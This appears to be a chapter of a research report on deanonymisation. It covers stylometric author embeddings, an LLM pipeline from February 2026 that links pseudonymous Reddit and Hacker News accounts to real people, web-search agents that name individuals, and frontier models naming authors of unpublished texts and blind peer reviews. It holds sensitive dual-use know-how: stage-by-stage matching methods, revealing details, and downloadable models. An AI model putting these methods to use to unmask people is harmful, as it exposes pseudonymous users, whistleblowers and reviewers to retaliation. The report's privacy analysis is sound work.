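On each of the other sites, the Reddit version kept more than 80% of the score of a model trained on that site, while the other two versions did badly on Reddit. Training set size explains part of this. A Reddit version trained on only 100,000 authors scored 36.7% on fan fiction, about the same as the Amazon version. But expanding the Amazon training set to 250,000 reviewers improved its fan-fiction score by only about 1%, and expanding it to 500,000 added about another 1%.

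Rivera Soto and colleagues think the variety of topics on Reddit explains much of the rest. Word counts alone are enough to identify 32% of Amazon reviewers because people keep reviewing the same kinds of product, so a network can do well on Amazon by learning what people buy. This works less often on Reddit. Hiding 45% of the word pieces during training raised the Amazon version's score on Reddit from 24% to 26%, which suggests that removing words at random does little to stop the network from relying on topic. Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that these representations are not universal, despite the paper's title.

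Each of these searches also stayed within one site, matching reviews with reviews or comments with comments. They did not test whether a network that transfers well to Amazon can match a Reddit account to an Amazon reviewer.

### Same author or same subject

The training formula rewards the model for using anything that separates authors, including the subjects they write about. In a random batch, the model can easily tell a boat restorer's posts from those of 127 strangers because hardly any of the strangers mention boats.

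Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured the effect of topic by training two sets of networks to tell authors apart. For one set, the comments by different authors came from anywhere in a Reddit sample, and for the other they came from the same conversation, so that both authors were discussing the same thing. The researchers tested both sets on pairs of single comments, where an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

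| Where the strangers in the test came from | AUC, trained with random strangers | AUC, trained with strangers from the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Same subreddit | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Same conversation | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Most of the first network's apparent skill came from recognising subject matter. The second scored lower on the easy test, but its scores were about the same across all three tests, as expected if it relied mainly on style. The scores are low partly because each comparison used only two comments.

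The researchers sorted about 14,800 comments into seven clusters by their embeddings to see what the controlled network had learned. In one cluster, 97% of comments had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the other clusters. Another contained 22 of the 27 comments that spelled "didn't" without the apostrophe. In a third, 90% of comments used the curly apostrophe, which almost never appeared in the other clusters. Whether an apostrophe is curly often depends on the person's phone or keyboard, so some of what looks like style may reflect the device. That cue would be misleading if the nurse wrote about boats on a laptop and about drinking on her phone.

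Even comments from a single conversation can differ in content as well as style. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person probably did not write both. They also tried a harder test, in which the network sees an informal sentence and must choose between a formal version of it and an informal sentence about something else. The second is the correct choice if the network is judging style. The network trained with random strangers chose it 24% of the time and the best controlled network 42%, both below the 50% expected by chance.

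### What the PAN contests measured

For years the standard test of authorship verification was PAN, an annual series of contests in text forensics. In 2020 and 2021 contestants judged whether pairs of fan-fiction stories from different fandoms (communities devoted to a particular book, show or game) had the same author. The 2021 edition tested them on authors and fandoms absent from the training data, and the best AUC was 0.99, according to Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated September 2026).

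Changing fandom only partly changes the subject, since an author can write about romance or war in any fandom. The PAN organisers found that pairs of texts by the same author were more alike in topic than pairs by different authors. In a 2024 check that Wang describes, a program using only content words reached an AUC of 0.95, even on samples chosen to control for topic.

The 2022 and 2023 contests were much harder. They used texts by only 112 people and paired different kinds of writing, and the 2023 contest also paired writing with speech. One 2023 system had an AUC of 0.89 on essays paired with emails but 0.54 on interviews paired with emails. The 0.89 may be too high, because the organisers found that some of the essay and email test material overlapped with the training data. In 2022 they had warned that the fan-fiction scores may have given a "false impression that authorship verification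 is an almost solved problem".

PAN stopped running its task on verifying human authorship after 2023. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task that replaced it, in which systems decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. This is unrelated to whether two accounts share an owner. Researchers lost their common test of human authorship just as learned embeddings were becoming the standard method. Even that test had systems judge pairs of texts rather than search a large pool.

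### Author embeddings in 2025 and 2026

LUAR still led newer models at finding authors when *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. Its average MRR was 0.78, against 0.46 for CISR, the conversation-controlled network from Wegmann's 2022 study. CISR did better on tests of whether models ignore content, scoring 32% to LUAR's 11%, but no model did well on both kinds of test.

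The same trade-off appeared in pairs of passages from PAN's later contests on spotting a change of author. LUAR had an AUC of 0.87 and CISR 0.79 on pairs where the topic was enough to identify the answer. On the hardest pairs, where topic was no help, LUAR fell to 0.61 and CISR led with 0.66. StyleDistance, a 2025 model, came second on these. Its developers trained it on sentences written by a language model to have the same meaning but differ in one habit, such as the use of contractions.

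LUAR also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much larger language model that newer ones have since replaced, on a small search task. LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, against 59% for GPT-5.2, and used less than a 750th of the computation. The comparison tested one way of using a language model on one task, so it does not settle which approach is better for linking accounts.

Some recent gains come from changing how software compares texts. LUAR compresses a person's writing into a single list of numbers. Kulumba and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Wang reports, trained two versions of one network on the same data. The first averaged each text into one list, while the second kept a separate list for each passage and compared passages directly. The first version ranked the right author in the top 20 in 12% of searches, and the second did so in 50%. But the second version requires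 a searcher to store and compare many more numbers per account.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, September 2026) shows that recognising authors from little text remains hard. It tested 47 neural models on single documents in ten languages, without training them for the task. With 21,808 candidate documents, the best model put one by the right author in its top five for 26% of searches, compared with 20% for weighted word counts. The best verifier had an AUC of 0.97 and an error rate of 7.6%, but at that rate a search through the whole pool would wrongly flag about 1,660 documents.

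### Matching one kind of writing to another

A searcher may want to link a pseudonymous forum account to articles or reviews its owner published under a legal name. Wang reports that Fincke and Boschee (2024) found the right author in the top eight for 57% of searches within one genre but 22.5% across genres. Masking content words to reduce reliance on topic lowered both figures. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did better by producing a shortlist and then reranking it with a model whose training examples avoided topical clues. On two cross-genre test sets from a US intelligence research programme, this raised top-eight success by 22 and 34 percentage points over earlier systems.

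In August 2026, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer tested both kinds of search while developing a method for disguising whole accounts, described in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*. They first ran LUAR on unaltered Reddit posts about financial hardship by 250 people. With eight posts in each group, the right person was in the top eight every time, compared with 3% of the time for random guessing. However, 250 people is a tiny pool compared with Reddit.

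The cross-genre test used articles and tweets by 500 journalists at three newspapers, in the United States, Britain and India. Software rewrote either the tweets or the articles to hide the author, and a different embedding model was used to match the rewritten text to the other set. The right journalist was in the top eight in 5% to 15% of searches, depending on the rewriting method, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Unaltered text would presumably be easier to match. Tweets were a difficult case because many contain little beyond links, usernames and a brief reaction.

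### What anyone can download

LUAR is free to use. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced the public code in *New Repo* (2023), and the trained weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site's *LUAR-MUD* page offers the version trained on the Million User Dataset and links to the dataset. The model file is 330 megabytes, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. A second version, LUAR-CRUD, has the same licence.

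Khan and colleagues published their code and data splits, and Wegmann and colleagues published their code and data. Huang and colleagues released the *AuthBench* documents along with software for scoring models on them. Ma and colleagues released their code but did not publish their Reddit posts about poverty, which they will share only with verified researchers who agree not to identify or contact the writers.

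Someone searching for an account needs none of these collections, because the downloaded weights already contain what the network learned from a million users. The searcher only has to supply the posts to compare.

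## Matching accounts with language models: the experiments of February 2026

LUAR turns posts into numbers and provides no explanation for a match. A person comparing the nurse's accounts would notice that one username mentions a collie, a tidal harbour and night shifts, then look for another that mentions all three. In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues, a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, published experiments in which language models did this kind of matching on pools of up to 89,000 accounts.

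### The Netflix Prize attack

The team built on a 2008 attack that used film ratings instead of writing. Netflix had released its customers' ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan, who later worked on the 2012 blog study, and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few ratings could be enough to match a customer to a public profile on the film site IMDb.

Their approach gives rare tastes more weight than common ones. In the version that Lermen and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, the weight of a film that two people have both rated is

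w = 1 / log(1 + c)

where c is the number of ratings the film has. With natural logarithms, a film with 10 ratings gets a weight of 0.42 and one with 5,000 gets 0.12, so sharing the obscure film counts about three and a half times as much. The program reduces the weight when the two ratings or their dates differ, then ranks the candidates by how much they have in common.

A program like this needs a table of films and ratings. Until recently, a person had to read forum posts and fill in the table.

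### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues used language models to fill in the table and to do most of the matching. Their method has four stages:

1. Extract. A language model reads an account's posts and writes a short profile of the person, covering such things as home town, job, family and hobbies.
2. Search. The program computes an embedding of every profile and shortlists the candidates closest to the person it is looking for.
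3. Reason. A language model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target's and picks the likeliest match. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate. The program attaches a confidence score to each proposed match and abstains when the score is below a threshold.

The last two stages make up for weaknesses in the embeddings. In a test on Reddit histories, the closest profile was the right one for only about 60% of people, but the right one was among the closest 15 for about 80%. The researchers also ranked about 10,000 people, half of whom had a match in the pool, by the similarity of their closest candidate. The ranking was barely better than random at separating people who had a match from those who didn't, so someone relying on embeddings alone would hardly know when to abstain.

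Unlike LUAR's embeddings, these are general-purpose and place texts with similar meanings close together. The program applies them to a summary of each account, which does not preserve the writer's punctuation or spelling. For the Reddit histories, the summary was a list of tags. The team's invented example describes a paediatric nurse who keeps pythons, brews mead and has coeliac disease. They told the model to leave out traits of tone, such as sarcasm or swearing, because these were too common to help.

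In the nurse's case, one profile would be mostly about boats and the other mostly about drinking, and a match would depend on the harbour, the night shifts and the collie. Disguising her writing style would do little to protect her, but leaving those three details out of greyheron's posts would probably help a great deal, even if she kept the same style.

The researchers also counted where someone posted as a disclosure. The summary included a first comment in a subreddit for a city, an illness or a profession even if the comment was bland. This helps link two accounts when their owner uses both in the same forums, which the nurse does not.

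### Tests with known answers

Checking a guess about who owns a pseudonymous account would expose the owner, so the team built two kinds of test with answers they already knew.

For one kind, they found people who had linked their own accounts, such as Hacker News users whose biographies contained a link to their LinkedIn page. They used a language model to remove the link and anything else that would lead straight to the person in a web search, including names, personal websites, usernames and code repositories. The model replaced unique project names with generic descriptions but left in employers, universities, cities, hobbies and the names of colleagues.

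For the other kind, they split one Reddit user's history into two parts, treated the parts as separate accounts, and checked whether the method could match them.

Both designs probably make people easier to find, as Lermen and colleagues concede. Someone who has publicly linked their accounts may write more openly than someone in hiding, even after the link is removed, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account resembles a secret one. The security news site CyberScoop also stressed that the people identified were not trying to protect their privacy. A reader replying to Lermen and colleagues' online summary asked for a test on people who were.

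The size of this bias is unknown. For ethical reasons the team did not run the method on truly pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News accounts. They did try it on redacted interview transcripts that Anthropic had published, where they had to judge the matches by hand.

### An agent with a search engine

The simplest experiment used an agent, a language model that can run web searches and act on the results. The team gave it a description of a person, drawn from the person's posts and stripped of direct identifiers, and asked who the person was. The answer could be anyone with a trace on the web.

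| People searched for | Number | Right name | Wrong name | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with a LinkedIn link | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn link for résumé advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |

(The three outcomes in the top row add up to 337, one short of the total.)

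Investigating a Hacker News profile cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 for each user correctly named. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that people can no longer assume nobody will spend hours or days investigating them.

The Reddit samples are too small to estimate precision reliably. One more wrong answer in the résumé group would have lowered precision from 90% to 82%. The drop in recall to 25% is more informative. Many people in the résumé group wrote about software engineering in general terms, without naming employers or projects, and the agent usually gave no answer for them.

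Lermen and colleagues admit that they can't tell how much of the agent's success is due to the model and how much to the search engine. Wen and Li (2026) tried to separate the two in *AgentDoxx*. They had a language model write 822 interviews based on public details of real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, then asked other models to name the person behind each one. All four models tested both with and without web search had better precision and recall with it. One of them, Kimi K3, gave a high-confidence name for 12.3% of the interviews without search and 39.4% with it, and the precision of those names hardly changed.

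Wen and Li also found that when the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the model named them more than 88% of the time, so the harder step was finding the person in the first place. The result has the same bias as the Hacker News test, because people who invite the public to question them online are easier to find than most.

### From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account

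To measure the four stages separately, the team replaced the open web with a fixed pool. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Like the former partner's search, this one starts from a name and looks for an account.

The search stage cut the pool to 100 candidates for each person. A cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, picked one candidate or none, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. For comparison, the team ran a Netflix-style matching program on 332 professional attributes, such as employers, schools, cities and programming languages. The table shows recall at thresholds that give 90%, 98% and 99% precision.

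| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

"Effort" is a setting for how much computing the model does before it answers. Raising it made no real difference at 90% precision but helped at 99%, where almost every match the method makes has to be correct.

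A recall of 45.1% at 99% precision means the method matched 445 people correctly and made at most four mistakes. One or two confident errors can therefore move the threshold and change the recall considerably. This may be why Lermen and colleagues give a second figure, 33.0%, for what seems to be the same test when they discuss larger pools. Their two recall figures at 90% precision, 54.2% and 55.2%, are much closer, so they are safer to quote.

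The Netflix-style program ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its recall was much lower, at one person in 987, because its scores barely distinguished correct first choices from wrong ones.

Every LinkedIn user in this test had a Hacker News account in the pool, so the 99% precision doesn't measure how often the method would match someone who has never used Hacker News to a stranger's account.

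### Film fans on Reddit

The film test was closer to the original Netflix problem. The researchers took 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted on both Reddit's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, such as one for horror films. They treated each person's posts in the main forum as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another. A language model reduced the posts to film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and the method had to match the accounts using only those details.

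| Films mentioned in both accounts | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| Everyone | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Recall rises steeply with the number of films in common, the clearest evidence in the study that each further disclosure makes a person easier to find. But the 48.1% figure applies to 241 people, about 2.5% of the pool.

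The team left out everyone whose two accounts had no film in common. These people would have been impossible to match this way, so leaving them out made matching look easier. The team also removed everything except films, which made matching look harder, because a real searcher would keep remarks about a job or a home town.

### One Reddit history cut in two

In the largest test, the team divided each user's Reddit comments by date and discarded a year of comments between the two parts, so that they could not match two comments about the same news story. They kept only people who were active for at least three years and had at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. They then searched for 5,000 people in a pool of 10,000 later comment histories, half of which belonged to other people.

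This test used a different form of calibration. A small model, GPT-5-mini, compared proposed matches two at a time and picked the more plausible one. The program then paired winners with other winners, as in a chess tournament, and after 15 rounds it ranked all the matches by their results.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
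| Extract and search | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and the tournament | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The tournament needs thousands of matches to compare, so it suits someone unmasking a whole site but not a man who only wants to find greyheron. It also doesn't always beat the confidence scores. When the team added it to the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.6%, against 8.7% for the confidence scores. In that test, GPT-5-mini was re-sorting matches that a much stronger model had already checked.

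In their abstract, Lermen and colleagues report "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", compared with almost zero for the best method without a language model, but don't say which test produced the figure. It almost certainly comes from the split histories, even though recall there was 67.3%, which rounds to 67%. The other possible source is the LinkedIn test, where recall was 68.3%, but only in a pool cut to 1,000 candidates. The abstract they submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference describes the LinkedIn and film tests but omits both the split histories and the 68% figure. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, also identifies the split histories as the test that matched about two-thirds of users.

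The study's best-known figure is the success rate for matching two halves of one active user's account, when the user had no reason to change anything between them. It does not measure the chance of finding the legal name behind a username.

### How weak the older method was

The near-zero scores for Netflix-style matching are partly due to the data the team gave it. The 2008 attack used ratings that customers had entered themselves. In the film test, a language model estimated the ratings from the tone of people's comments. In the split histories, the program received only a list of the subreddits where each person had commented, without the text of the comments.

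The older approach, classical matching, does much better on data that suit it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, returned to the Netflix problem and tested the case with the least information about each customer. Classical matching identified 56.0% of people and language-model agents identified 79.2%. The agents had a real advantage, but it was much smaller than the gap between almost nothing and two-thirds.

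Lermen and colleagues also did not test any software that recognises writing style, so "the best non-LLM method" in their abstract means the best one they tried. LUAR's 66% on Reddit can't be compared with recall at 90% precision, because it is the share of searches that put the right account in the first eight results, and those searches did not involve a one-year gap. Lermen and colleagues suggest combining style with content as future work.

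### When most people have no second account

In nearly all these tests, every person searched for had a match in the pool. Precision falls when few people have one, as the team's precision formula showed earlier.

A hypothetical method finds the right account for 50% of people who have a match, names a wrong account for 5% of them, and names a wrong account for 1% of people who have no match. If everyone has a match, its precision is 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. If only one person in 100 has a match, a search for 10,000 people finds the right account for 50 of the 100 who have a match and a wrong one for 5 of them. It also names a wrong account for 99 of the 9,900 who have no match. Precision falls to 50 / 154, about 32%, mostly because of the errors for people who have no match.

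Lermen and colleagues measured such false alarms on the split histories by adding 5,000 people who had no match in the pool, though they could do this only for the versions without the tournament. From this they calculated that recall at 90% precision stays at about 9% or higher even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, a trend they called surprising.

In a million searches, 100 people would have a match, and at 9% recall the method would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only one wrong match. Nearly all of the million searches have no match to find, so the false-alarm rate has to be about one in a million.

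A test on 5,000 people cannot measure a rate that low. A single false alarm would be a rate of 200 in a million searches, and precision would fall to about 4%. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 set off a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of zero, precision no longer depends on how many people have no match, so the curve flattens instead of falling to zero.

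The absence of false alarms in 5,000 tries is encouraging, but by the usual statistical rule it shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about three in 5,000. At that rate, a million searches would produce 600 false alarms and nine correct matches, a precision of 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million people without a match and no false alarms. By my calculation, the test as run supports 90% precision at 9% recall only where at least about one person in 18 has a match. Even this is a little generous, because it assumes the threshold was fixed in advance, while the researchers find recall at a given precision by adjusting the threshold until the results reach that precision.

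The 9% figure may still be correct. Some people disclose so much that a match is unmistakable, and a careful searcher might find them even if they are very rare. The experiment was too small to show how many such people there are.

The team's broader defence is that selection bias inflates recall but not false alarms, since a well-calibrated searcher should not guess wrongly more often about ordinary people than about the test subjects. That is reasonable for people who disclose little, because the searcher will mostly abstain. It is less convincing for pools where several people may share the same details. There may be one nurse who works nights, lives by a harbour and owns a collie among 10,000 assorted Reddit users, but several among a million. A forum for nurses would probably have more of them than a general forum of the same size.

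### Larger pools

Lermen and colleagues also estimated how the method would do on pools much bigger than theirs. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 90% with 10 candidates, 68.3% with 1,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. The points lie close to a line on which each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

The line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Search without reasoning falls faster, to 12% at a million and zero at 10 million. For the split histories, the researchers drew a line through only three pool sizes, the largest 10,000, and estimated about 35% for a million. They call this estimate coarse and warn of large margins of error.

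The line fits well over the measured range, and it is strong evidence that a pool the size of a large forum gives little protection to someone who discloses as much as these users did. Beyond that, it becomes speculative. The reasoning stage can't recover an account that the search stage has left off the shortlist, and a shortlist of 100 from 100 million candidates keeps only one account in a million. The estimates, like the measurements, also assume that everyone has a match.

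However, newer models have replaced all of those in the study. Tests in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) showed that removing names and similar identifiers from a text protects its author much less when a stronger model does the searching.

### Memory or inference

The models may have matched some of the accounts from memory. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the training data of most language models. A model could have seen the line that the researchers later deleted from a Hacker News biography, or both halves of a Reddit history under one username. The models that compare accounts see a summary listing traits instead of the original posts, which makes recognition harder but doesn't rule it out.

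The team's main evidence against memory as the explanation is that recall rose when the models spent more effort on reasoning. In the film test, high effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, later asked newer models to name the author of a single text without web search, and found that accuracy depended on both reasoning effort and how much of the author's writing was in the training data. This weakens the team's argument, because more effort may simply help a model use what it remembers.

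In Wen and Li's experiment, three models that anyone can download, working without web search, named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews, which gives some idea of how much memory can contribute. The people interviewed had pages about themselves online, so a model is more likely to remember them than to remember an ordinary forum member.

Lermen and colleagues answer that memorization would not reduce the threat, because the training data includes so many social media sites. That is true for a Reddit user deciding whether to worry, but memorization and inference expose different people. A model can have memorized only people who wrote a good deal, on sites its developers copied, before its training ended. Inference works even on last week's posts from a site no developer has copied, provided they contain enough details. The nurse has nine years of posts as lugger52 and eighteen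 months as greyheron, so a model is more likely to have memorized her posts about boats. A searcher would have to infer the rest from what she wrote about her nights, her harbour and her dog.

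## Naming the author of a single text: peer reviews, Reddit comments and unpublished essays

The journalist Kelsey Piper has a private test for new language models, in which she pastes in her own unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. In a post of 17 April 2026, which SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reproduces, she said that models generally gave "flattering wrong answers". That week Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, identified her from 125 words of a draft political column.

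*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes further trials on texts that, unlike a political column, are not close to Piper's usual work. Without searching the web, the model also named her as the author of a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel to identify her. To check whether her account was revealing her identity, she had a friend repeat the test on his computer and tried it again through the API, which other software uses to send text to a model. The model still named her.

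None of these texts was online, so the model could not have memorised them. It must have drawn on what it had learned from her large body of published writing.

### What other writers found

FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* quotes the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle. Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, and fewer of a eulogy for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Claude identified him too, although he considers himself one of the most minor people to have written anything online. His text described a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he thinks he had mentioned online perhaps three times. Claude did not name him when he sent his request without the description.

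Werdmüller was harder to identify in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*. The model named him from a few paragraphs about social media and journalism, which he writes about regularly. When he gave it a passage from one of his short stories, it listed several better-known authors but did not consider any of them a confident match.

Few of these writers reported how often the model failed, but Järviniemi did in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* ("truesight" is slang for this ability). He gave the model two short chat messages, translated from Finnish, and asked 30 times who wrote them. It named him 12 times and gave his surname with the wrong first name once. The other 17 times it named a better-known Finnish writer from the same online community. In another trial he shortened a 500-word essay until the model stopped recognising him. Cutting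 a sentence about his own motives reduced its success from six times in 12 to none, which suggests that the model was using his manner as well as his subject.

Piper saw the same kind of mistake when she tested passages by friends who publish little under their own names. The model couldn't identify them, and for one friend's messages in a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member, both of whom have a public presence. Friends pick up each other's habits of phrasing, and the model seems to attribute those habits to whichever friend has the most writing in its training data. A little-known writer may therefore go unidentified while a better-known friend is wrongly named.

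A reader of Piper's article suggested another explanation for her results, that the model may have learned that she asks models this question and so tried her name first. A finding by Järviniemi makes this kind of bias plausible. When he gave the model one bland sentence about a conversation with the writer's mother and it offered a guess, it most often named one famous blogger. A model that favours famous names will correctly identify famous people more often than it could from their writing alone.

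Account settings can also distort a trial. Another reader got wrong names at first, then realised that most came from a list of favourite writers in their own settings. After they deleted the list, the model kept answering "Kelsey Piper". All these trials share another weakness, because people the model fails to identify have little reason to write an article about it.

### Buterin's challenge

In 2026, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set a public test in which people knew the author and had to find the text. He announced on X that he had published a document about Ethereum under another name this decade, and that perhaps 200 to 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important. He told his followers to find it, and one of them did with the help of an AI.

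To hide his style, Buterin wrote the document in Chinese in 2024, had a language model on his own computer translate it into English, and corrected the translation by hand. By his account, this disguised only his prose, and the AI still detected his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms.

This search was easier than most because the searchers knew that the document existed, what it was about and roughly when he had published it, and they could guess wrong any number of times before he confirmed the right answer. A stranger trying to unmask a whistleblower gets no such confirmation. But the case shows that someone with technical skill and a deliberate plan can misjudge what to hide.

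### One text and nothing else

In December 2026, Iyyer and eleven co-authors, most of them at the University of Maryland, ran the first large test of whether models could name a writer from a single text, covering thousands of writers. They gave each model one text and asked for the author's name, a confidence level and the evidence behind the answer. The model had no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The experiments of February 2026 had supplied at least one of these.

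The researchers chose texts whose authorship a model could not have memorised. Some had never been public, and the researchers collected the rest after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest model they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November, but its training data ends in June. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person, or the right username for Reddit comments.

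| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for a 2020 conference, never public | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Reviews by six volunteers, never public | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| New research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
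| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| New journal reviews, signed by the reviewer | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

Without a list of candidates, a random guess would almost never be right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that anyone can download and run, scored between 2% and 8%. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older.

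The score for journal reviews is low partly because Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for under 4% of those and 39% of the rest.

### What this means for peer review

Scientific journals and conferences usually hide reviewers' names from authors, so that a reviewer can recommend rejecting a powerful person's paper without fear of revenge. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers.

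The 15,136 reviews, written by 3,342 people, came from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé, one of the study's authors, had access to them because he was a programme chair there in 2020. He ran these experiments himself, with approval from his university's ethics board, and shared only totals with his colleagues. Fable 5.2 could not have seen any of the reviews linked to a name, so it had to identify the reviewers from their other writing, mostly papers and perhaps talks or posts.

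ICML had also published a list of its reviewers, as conferences often do to thank them, so a rejected author could find the names as easily as Daumé did. When Daumé gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names along with each review, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the best possible score was 84%. The model therefore picked the right name for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was listed.

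The subject of a journal article reveals little about who reviewed it. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the article's title and abstract, and 28% of the time from the review itself. In one review that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly, the reviewer had described themselves as a wellbeing researcher and taken a specialist's position on whether economic growth makes people happier, which left only a few experts. According to the model's explanation, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax then ruled out most of the others.

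Some reviewers also recommend their own papers, which makes them easier to identify. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these. Telling reviewers to avoid self-citation would remove the easiest clue, but the model also named 17% of the reviewers who had not cited themselves, and they made up most of those it named.

Authors are exposed too, although their case is harder to judge because a paper's subject is a strong clue to who wrote it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, including four other experts in the same area. The best model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, were right 11% of the time.

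Gloire and Mitra call this a nearly fourfold improvement, but the human participants did worse than the 20% expected from choosing at random among five names. This suggests that something about the task misled them, so chance is the better baseline. The model doubled it, which is a real but modest advantage. The model's accuracy also depended on how closely the wrong candidates matched the paper. Its shortlist, usually about two names, included the true author 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. When they were the closest matches, the shortlist grew to nearly three names and included the true author only about half the time.

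These were older models, chosen so that the papers would postdate their training. Iyyer's team gave Opus 5.5 the full text of 34 new papers on language technology with no list of candidates, and it named a co-author of 76% of them. When given only the title and abstract and asked who worked on the problem, it named a co-author for 53%. A reviewer who knows the field could often make the same guess, so much of this exposure predates language models. The models have added more to the ability to find out which colleague wrote a harsh review.

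### Who the models recognise

The researchers gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the answers. They used this score as a proxy for how much of the person's writing was in the model's training data, which they could not measure directly because the developers do not share that data with outsiders.

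The rating was a good predictor of whether a model would identify a writer. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and correctly named the reviewer on 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 identified no one from 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. On Reddit, its rating was a better predictor than posting activity of which accounts it would identify.

An account's activity still mattered a great deal. The table sorts the Reddit comments by how many posts and comments the account made in the same subreddit in the year ending in May 2026.

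| Earlier posts and comments there | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 named the account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The 69% figure applies to people who post in one forum more than once a day. Nearly half of the comments came from accounts with 50 posts or fewer, which the model usually got wrong. Because the busiest users also contributed the most comments, the overall figure of 31% overstates the risk to a typical user in the sample. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the users at least once.

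The sample was unusual because every comment had at least 200 words and the researchers had asked Claude to suggest subreddits where people write at that length. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of the comments on a forum for C++ programmers but only 13% of those on a forum for questions about anthropology. The team suspects that AI developers favour programming forums when they choose training data.

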